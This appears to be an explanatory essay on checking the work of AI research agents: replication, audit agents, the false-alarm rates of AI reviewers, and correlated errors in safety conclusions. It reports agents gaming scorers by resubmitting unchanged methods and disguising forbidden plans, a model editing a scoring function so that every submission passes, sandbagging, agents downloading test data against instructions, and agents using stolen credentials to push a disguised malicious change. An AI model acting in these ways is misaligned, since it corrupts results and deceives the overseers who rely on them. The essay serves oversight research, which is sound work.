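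Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%, and the geometric mean is zero if any one benchmark doesn't improve. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for exploiting flaws in a stated goal), with 82% for deception.

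The researchers held out one further benchmark for each failure and never mentioned it to the agents. On all ten held-out benchmarks, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. The deception test was a separate benchmark, while the power-seeking test consisted of new games from a benchmark the agents had already used. In a separate trial where agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

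Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores could no longer serve as a final test of the chosen ones. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke the bad behaviour, converses with the trained model for one, three or five turns, and has a judge score the worst moment. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length. They also helped when used to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

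For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the failures, and produced 30 in total. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the people could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer test would let people revise their proposals too, and would train the agents' winning methods again with new seeds before comparing them.

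The agents still gamed the scorer, although less successfully than in April. After the runs, a monitoring model read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases it flagged. The review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts, only one of which, a lucky resubmission, had reached the top three on its leaderboard. The 2.4% is a minimum, because it leaves out any cheating that the monitor missed.

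In another trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, the trained model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This trial was closer to real use than those on small models, but the agent was optimising the model's Petri score throughout, whereas the main experiment used Petri as a final test. The 65% therefore needs to be confirmed with a different test.

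It is harder to measure whether any of these methods will work on future models. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists this among the safety problems that are difficult to turn into a score for agents to optimize.

### A narrower title

By early September, Chen and colleagues had retitled the August paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. The summary now describes the methods as "largely" preserving the models' general abilities and the human proposals as "one-shot". Chen and colleagues do not appear to have given a reason for the changes, but each one corresponds to a weakness in the evidence.

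To pass the ability check, a method had to avoid a statistically clear drop on any of three tests. The test of following instructions had only 200 prompts, so it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. According to Chen and colleagues, scores on this test fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, so the pattern is clear only when the ten results are considered together. If the drops were independent noise, the chance of all ten scores falling would be 1 in 1,024. The real chance is higher because several methods started from the same model, but a small loss of ability is still a much better explanation than luck.

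### When copies repeat the same mistake

One way to replicate an agent's finding is to give another agent the same task, but the two agents' agreement may be weak evidence if both run on the same model. In April, agents without distinct starting points soon settled on a few ideas, mainly having the student model learn from its own outputs. In August, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used one technique, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used another. The August agents also shared a literature survey and could read one another's results, so the shared model was not the only cause of the similarity. Arcadia Impact's repeated runs were also much alike.

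These observations concern ideas, and nobody has measured how often copies of a model make the same experimental mistake. There is reason to expect shared mistakes, though. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that agents' outputs may be more correlated than people's because the agents share weights, data and training.

Even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit of running extra copies of an agent. Suppose an agent misreads the rule for garbled labels 10% of the time. If three agents make this mistake independently, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. Now suppose half of the misreadings come from an ambiguous sentence that misleads every copy. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three are wrong together about 5% of the time. That is 50 times as often as when the mistakes are independent, and adding more copies hardly lowers the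 rate.

A team can make a replication more independent by giving the second agent the claim and the definitions but not the first agent's code, logs or explanation. The team can also use a model from another developer, although such models learn from much of the same public text. A person can write a second version of a small, critical part, such as the tally script, in an hour. Instructions can also lead agents to use different methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model considered novel, the novelty score of the winning method against flattery rose from 39 to 64. That method did worse in the Petri conversations than the more conventional winner, whereas the novel method against power seeking did much better. For a replication, a different approach is useful even if it scores lower, because it is less likely to share the original's flaws.

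### Spending a limited budget

In the deception experiment, the checks that use the least compute require no training. The team can recompute the rates from the saved answers, write a second tally script, and test the models it has kept on new prompts. These steps check the scorer and the choice of prompts. The team should finish them before starting new runs, because if the scorer is faulty, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

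Suppose the team can then do 20 training runs. It could train ten models by each method from the original starting model, and the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. It could also use five different starting models, with two runs per method on each. If runs vary by the same amount on every starting model and the method helps each one equally, the overall average difference is just as precise, and the result covers five starting models instead of one. But the difference for any one starting model has a standard deviation of 1 point, so a test at the 5% level would miss a real two-point improvement about half the time. The team should run all 20 on one starting model if the report's claim is about that model, and spread them across several if the claim is about models in general.

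The winning methods from a long search should be rerun first, because selection has inflated their scores and confirming them takes much less time than finding them. The 1,601 attempts in the August study took roughly 800 hours of training, at half an hour each. Five new runs of each of the ten winning methods would take 25 hours, about 3% of that time. Findings that other experiments build on should come next.

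The team should spend some of its replication budget on randomly chosen findings, because checking only important results leaves the error rate of the rest unknown. If agents produced 200 findings and two of ten random replications fail, the best estimate is that 20% of all the findings would fail, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. That interval is wide, but it rules out an error rate of 1%. The team should choose the findings after the agents have submitted their work, so that the agents can't take special care over the ones that will be checked.

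## Review by other agents and by people

Reviewing an experiment mostly means reading its records, which avoids the computing power needed to repeat it. Agents write more than people can read, so a team will usually want an audit agent to do much of the reading. How far the team can rely on that agent's approval depends on how independent it is and how often it is wrong.

### What makes a review independent

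A review is independent if the agent under review can't steer its outcome. Four questions help to judge this, here applied to the deception experiment:

| Question | Little independence | More independence |
|---|---|---|
| What does the reviewer see? | The report and the files that the research agent picked out | All records, taken from storage that the research agent can't edit |
| Which model is it? | A copy of the research agent | A model from another developer, or a person |
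| Who instructs it? | The research agent, which asks it to confirm the drop to 28% | Somebody with no stake in the result, who asks it to look for errors |
| Can it block the result? | No, the research agent decides how to respond | Yes, the 28% stays out of the report until somebody resolves the objection |

A reviewer's independence, access to the work, and authority can't substitute for one another. A model from another developer that sees only the final tally script will miss the change to the rule for garbled labels, just as a copy of the research agent would. A reviewer that sees both versions of the script may find the change, but if it can only advise, the research agent can add a footnote and leave the reported number as it is.

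### The paper alone, or the code and logs as well

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews of 117 computer science papers. Three agents wrote the papers in a test environment called ResearchArena, each making three attempts at each of 13 topics. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored each paper from its text on the ten-point scale used by the machine learning conference ICLR. Three agents then reviewed each paper with read-only access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected every paper, its files and both sets of reviews.

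| Author of the papers | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

A review tool that saw only the text scored Claude Code's papers as high as the average human submission to ICLR (5.42) and half a point above Codex's. When reviewers could also see the files, Claude Code's lead almost vanished. Presentation seems to explain part of the difference. Kimi Code's papers on topics that need GPUs scored higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the text, but lower when reviewers saw the code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can easily make papers in these well-established fields look polished but have more trouble running the experiments correctly.

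The drop in scores doesn't measure the value of the files exactly, because the two reviews also used different reviewers and instructions. The Stanford tool is also a weak judge. In a test on 200 human-written ICLR submissions, it favoured accepting 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. The mismatch rates are firmer evidence because people checked them against the files. According to Zhang and colleagues, both kinds of AI review were still too generous, and none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Newer models have since replaced the ones the agents ran on, so the mismatch rates are probably out of date.

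*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences use the authors' code to generate the paper-like summary that reviewers read first, along with a table that links each claim to its scripts, settings and logs. This would give authors less control over how reviewers first encounter the work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a research format in which software does the objective checks and people exercise judgement. Both proposals depend on how accurate the automated checks are.

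### Errors planted in a report

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit agent could detect errors planted in a research report. DiscoveryAgent is a research system for the natural and social sciences. It saves its full state after every step and keeps its code under version control, and audit agents can search both. The researchers took 50 claims from the final report of a project that classified variable stars, and altered 25 of them by changing numbers, exaggerating effects, deleting stated limitations or claiming validation that had never taken place. They did this five times with different selections of claims. An audit agent then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The audit agent ran on GPT-5.6-Sol because Claude had inserted the errors.

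Their measure was the F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × errors caught / (2 × errors caught + false alarms + errors missed)

The auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone. With only the report, it more likely labelled many claims "uncertain" than guessed, because flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. An "uncertain" label counted as a miss, but it is a reasonable answer for a reviewer with nothing to check the claims against.

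The records also had to be well organised. Auditors did worse on records from two other research systems. One system's report had warned that the same data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. When the researchers deleted this warning, all three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. In another case, a coverage figure in a report was inflated from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found pointed to a different file for the true value. The developers of DiscoveryAgent designed this comparison, but the failures they describe would be easy to repeat with any team's records.

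An auditor in this test had to find contradictions between a report and its records. It would miss an error that appears in both, such as the 28% that the reorganised tally script produced. Queen and colleagues note that their results do not measure whether the science is correct.

Audit agents did help find such errors elsewhere in the project. In a study of protein mutations, one traced some suspicious predictions to test data that the research agent had downloaded against instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The team went back to the checkpoint before that round, tightened the restrictions and continued. In a genetics study, an audit found that the research agent had treated genes as related because their symbols began with the same letters. Nobody had planted these faults, so there is no way to tell how many similar ones the audits missed.

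### People with and without an audit agent

The second DiscoveryAgent experiment tested whether audit agents help human reviewers. The researchers had an agent write a paper about an unfinished protein project and inserted 36 errors, leaving out those that were very easy or nearly impossible to find. Eight machine learning researchers each had an hour to review it. Four of them, chosen at random, received the paper and the code. The other four also received the full records and an audit agent that could search them.

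| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per person, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but its cause is unclear because the second group had two advantages, an AI assistant and better records. The instructions barred the first group from using any AI tool, even an editor with AI features, and allowed only ordinary keyword search. An ordinary coding agent with the paper and code might have helped the first group nearly as much. Two more groups would have separated the two effects, one with the records but no AI and one with an AI assistant but only the code. With four people per group, one unusually skilled reviewer could also have a sizeable effect on the average.

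Even the reviewers with an audit agent each found fewer than a tenth of the planted errors, so a paper that passes an hour of this kind of review may still contain many mistakes. They also reported 19 problems that matched no planted error, which could be false alarms or real faults in the agent-written paper.

### When the author ignores a correct review

A reviewer can correctly identify a fault without improving the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. One question, about how to control the personas that language models adopt, is close to alignment research. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and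 the other 1, both clear rejections.

Checking within the projects worked well. The main agent in each project could delegate work to subagents and was instructed to double-check their reports. The researchers found five cases in the logs in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent caught all five, and none reached the final paper. Five is a small sample, though, and excludes any misreport that both the main agent and the researchers missed.

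The agents also had to submit their drafts for AI review, both to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and to three outside tools. The subagent did not recommend acceptance in any round, and its criticisms often matched those of the human experts. For example, one expert objected that the traits studied in the persona project appeared "hand-picked", and the AI review used the same word. The agent on the other project tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data and concluded that no method could work. An expert called this "a huge leap", and the AI review pointed out that six failed attempts did not prove the general claim.

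The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design. Kirgis and colleagues think one reason is that the reviews listed fatal problems next to trivial ones, so the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the most lenient reviewer, the Stanford tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. One agent never used the strongest outside tool, although the researchers had paid for it.

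A research agent should therefore not choose its own reviewers or decide whether it has answered their objections. If an audit agent objects that the 28% comes from a single run, the research agent could add the word "preliminary" and leave the headline unchanged. A stricter rule would require every serious objection to end in a new experiment, a withdrawn claim, or a decision by a named person to overrule the reviewer.

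That rule could do harm if the reviewer objects to everything. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects every paper would have looked just as accurate. A team should test an audit agent on sound work as well as flawed work before giving it the power to block results.

### METR's AI analysts

METR had to rely on AI reviewers when it investigated OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which about 700 agents attacked the AI hosting site Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. The task resembled reviewing research, since the investigators had to establish from long records what agents had done and why. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 worth of model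 calls and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigator Ryan Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*.

The analysts made some plain errors. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it drafted a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

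A less obvious problem was that analysts often adopted the view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst, which used the same model, to check the account, it made the error worse. It suggested that the account might be too harsh because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the unauthorised message board where the agents had organised the attack.

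Wijk and colleagues did not catch an analyst lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if one had. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators believe a person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But no person could have read the transcripts in the time available, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller investigation.

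The investigators had firmer evidence where they could check an answer against known facts. To check whether their transcripts were complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the action that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and they tested their method on 20 actions whose exact times they got from OpenAI.

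An audit agent in the deception experiment could also adopt the research agent's view. If it first reads that a run "was dropped because training was unstable", it may repeat this as fact. The team could instead give it the training curves of all runs and the exclusion rule, ask which runs the rule excludes, and only then show it the research agent's explanation.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

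METR's difficulties led Hall and Thompson (2026) to measure AI auditors more systematically. For their paper, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, they used a METR collection of logs from agents working on software and research tasks, which people had labelled for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson looked for reward hacking, or cheating to get a better score, and for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In one log, a model that was supposed to write a programming system edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. All the auditors recognised this as cheating.

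When Hall and Thompson set the auditors to wrongly flag 5% of the innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. These rates may not hold for natural sandbagging, because most of the examples came from models that researchers had instructed to sabotage a task. Flagging more logs would catch more misbehaviour but also raise more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not reliable enough when people need to catch almost every case.

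A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare errors are. Suppose agents make 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 95% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- It flags 0.95 × 20 = 19 of the wrong claims.
- It also flags 0.05 × 980 = 49 correct claims.
- Of its 68 flags, 19 are right, which is 28%.

In general, if a share π of the claims is wrong, and the reviewer catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

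share of flags that are right = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

With s and f fixed at 95% and 5%, the results vary widely:

| Wrong claims among 1,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 95% |
| 200 | 230 | 83% |
| 20 | 68 | 28% |
| 5 | about 55 | 9% |

The top row resembles the DiscoveryAgent test, in which half the claims were wrong. This reviewer would get an F1 score of 0.95 there but only 0.43 on the set of claims with 20 errors, although it is no worse at reviewing. A team therefore can't expect a reviewer to get the same score on the team's own reports as on a test full of planted errors.

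The flags are still useful. If a person needs 15 minutes to check a claim, checking the 68 flagged claims takes 17 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. Only one of the 932 claims that the reviewer passed is wrong. But a flag is a reason to look at the evidence, and a team that automatically rejected every flagged claim would lose 49 correct ones to remove 19 errors.

The same arithmetic explains why an imperfect auditor can estimate how common errors are. If the reviewer flags a share q of all claims, then

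π = (q − f) / (s − f)

With 68 flags, this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct even though most of the individual flags are wrong. The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If the true rate is 6% but the team believes it is 5%, the team will get about 78 flags and estimate that 3.1% of the claims are wrong.

### Measuring the reviewer

The team needs its own estimates of s and f, because both depend on the kind of claim and on the state of the records. The team can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting some on purpose, which are called seeded errors. In the deception experiment, the team could copy its reports and swap the rates of two methods, change "three runs" to "five runs", delete the sentence about crashed runs, or replace one version of the tally script with the other. It would mix these copies with unaltered ones, keep the list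 of changes where no agent can read it, and remove the altered copies afterwards.

A reviewer that catches all 20 seeded errors in a small test could still miss up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. Seeded errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, since most of them create a contradiction between two files. The team should add to the test mistakes that its agents have made, including mistakes that leave the files consistent with each other.

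To estimate the false-alarm rate, people have to check the flags on unaltered reports. They should also check a random sample of the claims that the reviewer passed, because the reviewer won't flag a type of error it doesn't recognise. If such an error affects 5% of the passed claims, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim. A sample of this size is too small to confirm that only one claim in a thousand is wrong.

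### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can remove many false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose it has the same accuracy and examines the 68 flags, and the team keeps only those on which both agree. About 18 wrong claims and two or three correct ones stay flagged, so almost 90% of the remaining flags are right. But if half of the first reviewer's false alarms come from something that misleads both, such as an ambiguous column name, about 26 correct claims stay flagged and only about 41% of the remaining flags are right.

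Reviewer models from different developers reached different verdicts on about a quarter of the papers in the second-judge test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. Disagreement shows that a second model adds information, but someone still has to find out which model is right. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model favours others from the same company, but their October results do not show whether it does.

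Refusals may limit which models a team can use as reviewers. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs at all when Hall and Thompson used METR's original prompt. A team should check that a reviewer completes its reviews and count a refusal as a missing review, not as an approval.

### When people rely too much on the reviewer

Someone who has checked 50 of an audit agent's approvals and found no problems has little reason to check the next one. METR's investigators knew their analysts were unreliable but still had to defer to them, because the analysts' reports were long and the quoted snippets made little sense without context. Reviewers should therefore have to cite the exact file and line behind each verdict, so that a person can check it in minutes.

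People who know the subject can also correct an audit agent. In the DiscoveryAgent study, one participant disputed a numerical error that the agent had reported, pointing to a figure in the paper. The agent found that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its objection. This was correct, but an agent that gives way to a confident person might also withdraw a valid objection. The team could test for this by planting errors and having someone dispute the agent's findings when it correctly reports them.

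The team could keep human reviewers attentive by asking them to judge a few claims before they see the audit agent's verdict, and by planting errors among the claims the agent has supposedly approved. People's time is probably best spent deciding which objections are fatal. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as human experts, but the experts were much better at telling which faults mattered.

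### Who is responsible for checking

Adding reviewers can reduce the amount of checking if each assumes that another will do it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues reported the same pattern in teams of AI agents working on software and consulting tasks. Compared with a single agent, teams tested their work for harm less often, found fewer problems, and were less likely to fix the ones they found.

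A single agent's work scored 0.241 higher on the study's safety measure than a team's. Once the researchers accounted for whether the agents had tested, discovered and fixed problems, the difference shrank by 84% to 0.039 and was no longer statistically significant. This adjustment can't prove that less checking caused the difference, because projects in which agents fix problems may differ in other ways. The researchers got better evidence by changing how the team worked. When they put one agent in charge of safety, the team's testing and fixing rose to about a single agent's level. A document of safety guidelines helped modestly but did not change how much the agents checked. Combining the document with a safety lead gave the most reliable improvement.

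Suppose one reviewer working alone would notice the changed tally script 80% of the time. If two reviewers each rely on the other and notice it only half the time, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.5², or 75%, which is lower than with a single reviewer.

The tasks in *Aligning AI Teams* did not include reviewing research, but the remedy takes little effort to try. In the deception experiment, the team could make one reviewer responsible for comparing the versions of the scorer and another for comparing the report with the cluster's list of runs. Each would have to submit the output of its check, even if it found nothing wrong, without seeing the other's verdict. If an output was missing, the person who approves the report would know that nobody had done that check.

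## Why sound experiments may not add up to a sound safety conclusion

A company that wants to release a new model has to combine many findings, like the one about deception, into one judgement about whether the model is safe. That judgement can be wrong even if every finding has a complete record and has passed review. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out why this may happen more often when agents do the research. They work at UK AISI, and they assume throughout that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument runs as follows:

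1. Alignment research contains tasks that people judge unreliably.
2. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
3. Agents also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for.
4. Agents' outputs are more closely correlated than those of separate people, because the agents share weights, data and training.
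5. A large body of agents' research can therefore support a confident conclusion that is wrong.

In most sciences, later work corrects such errors, but an overconfident company could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake in the alignment research.

### Tasks that people judge unreliably

Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear evaluation criteria, and "hard to supervise" if human judgement of the results is also systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, whereas deciding what an experiment implies about a future model is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they measure something else and judge how much it reveals. In the deception experiment, somebody has to decide whether answers to 5,000 awkward prompts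 predict how the model will behave when it has something to gain from lying. Even routine work involves such judgements, since an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour chooses which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

Studies of peer review support the claim that experts judge research unreliably. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study that tested 203 reviewers on a paper with ten major errors. The reviewers caught roughly one error in three, and 68% of them missed that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the machine learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This disagreement is weaker evidence, because random errors shrink when more people judge a paper, while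 systematic errors do not. The reviewers' failure to notice the unsupported conclusions looks more like a systematic error, since most of them made the same mistake.

Carlsmith (2025) replies in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Some alignment failures also have measurable outcomes, such as the ten in Anthropic's August study. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow. frmsaul points out that people also still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising. The premise therefore holds for part of alignment research, mostly the part Carlsmith calls conceptual, where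 experiments and formal methods do little to settle whether a claim is right. A safety assessment cannot avoid that part, because somebody has to decide what the measurements mean.

### Mistakes that survive training

Training an agent on reviewers' approval could mislead the people who rely on those reviewers, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes that are easy to spot and 100 that are hard, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. They catch 100 mistakes and miss 100. Suppose training then removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, leaving 10 easy ones and 90 hard ones. At the same catch rates, reviewers now catch 18 and miss 82. The work has improved, but the number of mistakes reviewers catch has fallen by 82% and the number they miss by only 18%. Anyone who measures progress by the mistakes reviewers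 catch will greatly overestimate it.

The best-known experiment on this effect has serious faults. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The paper reported that this training made models better at convincing people who had a few minutes to check an answer, without making the answers more accurate. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the experiment's code. In one task, the model had to answer questions about a story and argue for its answers. The code cut the stories so short that, by an AI model's estimate, 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that graded the answers did not see the story, so it could judge an argument only by whether it sounded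 right.

Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had ended at about 50% in the original experiment. They reran only one of the original settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original experiment showed how strong that incentive is in practice.

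Other evidence for the incentive is indirect. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training AI assistants on human feedback raised their satisfaction ratings and made them use misleading language more often. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites work in which rewording a paper without changing its content changed the scores that AI reviewers gave it. An agent trained on such scores could learn to write more persuasively without doing better research. None of these studies measured how much the incentive affects research agents, so the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

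### Mistakes that do not look human

As an example of an unfamiliar mistake, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the test file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the file name, it can tell that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

The agents that wrote the two machine learning papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* rejected promising ideas after testing them on small handmade or synthetic datasets, then presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. The human experts noticed these odd choices, but they had spent months on the same research questions, so their success is weak evidence that a reviewer with a few hours would notice them too.

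AI reviewers may notice some mistakes that people overlook. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of graduate students' data analysis projects and found that the two identified largely different problems. The AI reviewers were good at finding faulty code and invalid methods, but worse than people at judging what the statistics meant. Using both should therefore catch more unfamiliar coding mistakes, but it helps less with interpretation, which the safety argument depends on most and which people also judge unreliably.

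### Mistakes that agents share

Agents' shared training is only one source of correlation. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers also share biases and that studies share assumptions and methods. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. Scheming looks very unlikely if we treat the papers as independent, but if all ten assume the same wrong theory of why models behave as they do, they may all be wrong. The correlation can also appear suddenly. If every paper assumes that a model cannot interfere with its own training, they all stop being good evidence when a new model learns how to.

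Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Kohli counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

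n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation (φ) of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.39, slightly below the 0.44 for models from the same developer. A team that picks a reviewer model from another developer may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

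People share blind spots too. Kohli used the same formula to estimate that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three sets of such questions, about twice as many as the AI panels. This comparison favours people, because it counts the models' shared reading as an error whenever most people disagree with it. The models were also older, and the task was far simpler than reviewing research.

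Evidence from reviews of scientific papers is mixed on whether AI reviewers notice different problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. But in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71, while all the systems together caught 93. Kohli's judges voted, so a majority with the same misconception could outvote a correct minority, whereas Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system reported it. A team with several AI reviewers should therefore investigate each serious objection instead of taking a vote. This will produce more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

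### Five studies with one scorer

Suppose five studies all conclude that a new training method makes models more honest, and each has a 10% chance of containing an undetected error that invalidates it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five studies are wrong is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose all five studies use the same scorer, and there is a 5% chance that it has a fault that invalidates them all. Each study can still have a 10% chance of error, half of it from the scorer, but the chance that all five are wrong is now at least 5%, which is 5,000 times as high as it would be if their errors were independent. Someone who examined the studies one at a time would see no difference between the two cases. Ten more studies with the same scorer would still leave a risk of at least 5%.

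A second scorer helps if its faults are independent of the first one's. The table assumes that three studies use one scorer and two use the other, that each scorer has a 5% chance of a fault, and that every study still has a 10% chance of error overall.

| Scorers | Chance that all five studies are wrong | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No shared scorer | 0.001% | 41% |
| One shared scorer | 5% | 28% |
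| Two independent scorers | 0.26% | 31% |

If faults in the two scorers were as closely correlated as the errors of Kohli's judges, the chance that all five studies are wrong would be about 2%, eight times the figure in the table.

The right-hand column applies when the studies cover different risks, such as deception, flattery and power seeking, and the model is safe only if all of them are right. Sharing a scorer then lowers the chance of a false conclusion, because the errors occur together instead of being spread across more cases. A team therefore has to know whether its studies support the same claim or separate parts of a larger one before it can tell whether correlated errors raise or lower the risk.

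Faulty shared scorers are a practical concern. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges common in safety evaluations against 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy often fell to near chance under realistic test conditions.

People may respond by trusting agents' research less, and the main harm would then be wasted work rather than false confidence. But discounting each study separately does not correct for a fault they share. Suppose a cautious company assumes that each of the five studies has a 30% chance of error instead of 10%. If it still treats them as independent, it will estimate the chance that all five are wrong as 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, which is about a twentieth of the true figure.

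### Breaking the judgement into parts

Researchers have proposed several ways to supervise tasks that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Most of them divide the task into smaller ones. In a debate, for example, two AI agents argue about a claim until they narrow their disagreement to one point that a person can settle.

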